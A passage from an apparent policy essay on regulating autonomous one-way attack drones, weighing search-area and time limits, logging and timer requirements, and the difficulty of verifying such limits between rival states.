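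λAte

The model assumes that the drones assess each vehicle once and that there are always enough drones left to attack. If two vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour, a 20-minute search of 9 square kilometres will encounter about six. With a 1 percent error rate, the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.06. Doubling the sides of the square and searching for an hour raises the number of vehicles to 72 and the expected wrong attacks to 0.72, twelve times as many. Even if the software fails completely and attacks every vehicle it sees, the limit on the number of drones launched caps the number of attacks, so 12 one-way drones can make no more than 12.

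The formula doesn't include price. An officer who can't improve the software can still reduce the danger by choosing a smaller area, a shorter search or a place with less traffic, whether the weapon is a Harpy or a stealth bomber. Limiting the target type may reduce both the number of civilian objects that resemble a target and the chance that the software mistakes one for a target.

The main objection is that functional limits are hard to verify. They are software settings, and a soldier under pressure could widen the square or turn off the timer. Makers can also relabel functions. A company that wants to avoid senior review has a reason to call its drone semi-autonomous, just as class-based rules might give it a reason to call an expendable drone attritable. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by having independent testers try to make supposedly semi-autonomous drones select a target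 by themselves, and by publishing how many weapons it had reviewed, exempted and granted waivers.

Regulators can also write rules about the features that make class seem relevant. Any weapon that is likely to destroy its own records should leave behind a copy of its software and settings and, if it still has a link, send an image when it selects a target. Any weapon that may lose contact should have a timer that ends its search. Any large group of weapons that shares software should receive updates in stages. These rules would apply mostly to expendable drones, but they would also cover a reusable aircraft that a commander sent on a one-way mission.

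Saving a file before launch takes very little time and a timer costs almost nothing, which weakens any objection from Ukraine or another army fighting for survival that even these duties slow it down. Requiring the image is harder to justify because sending it may reveal where the drone is, and an army could reasonably ask for an exception when that would defeat the attack. A more serious objection is that too many rules will lead troops to ignore all of them. For soldiers who launch small drones from a trench, a short checklist for one-way drones would probably work better than a legal definition of autonomy. Class is useful for organizing such checklists, as long as the standard they apply is based on something other than class.

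Between rival states, verification is harder still. Russia is unlikely to let Ukrainian inspectors read the target settings on its drones, and the United States wouldn't show its own to China. Outsiders can sometimes count airframes in satellite photographs or examine wreckage, but neither reliably shows what the drones were programmed to do. A treaty could require each government to keep its launch records for several years and produce them after a suspected violation, but a government that had broken the rules would have a strong motive to hide or destroy them.
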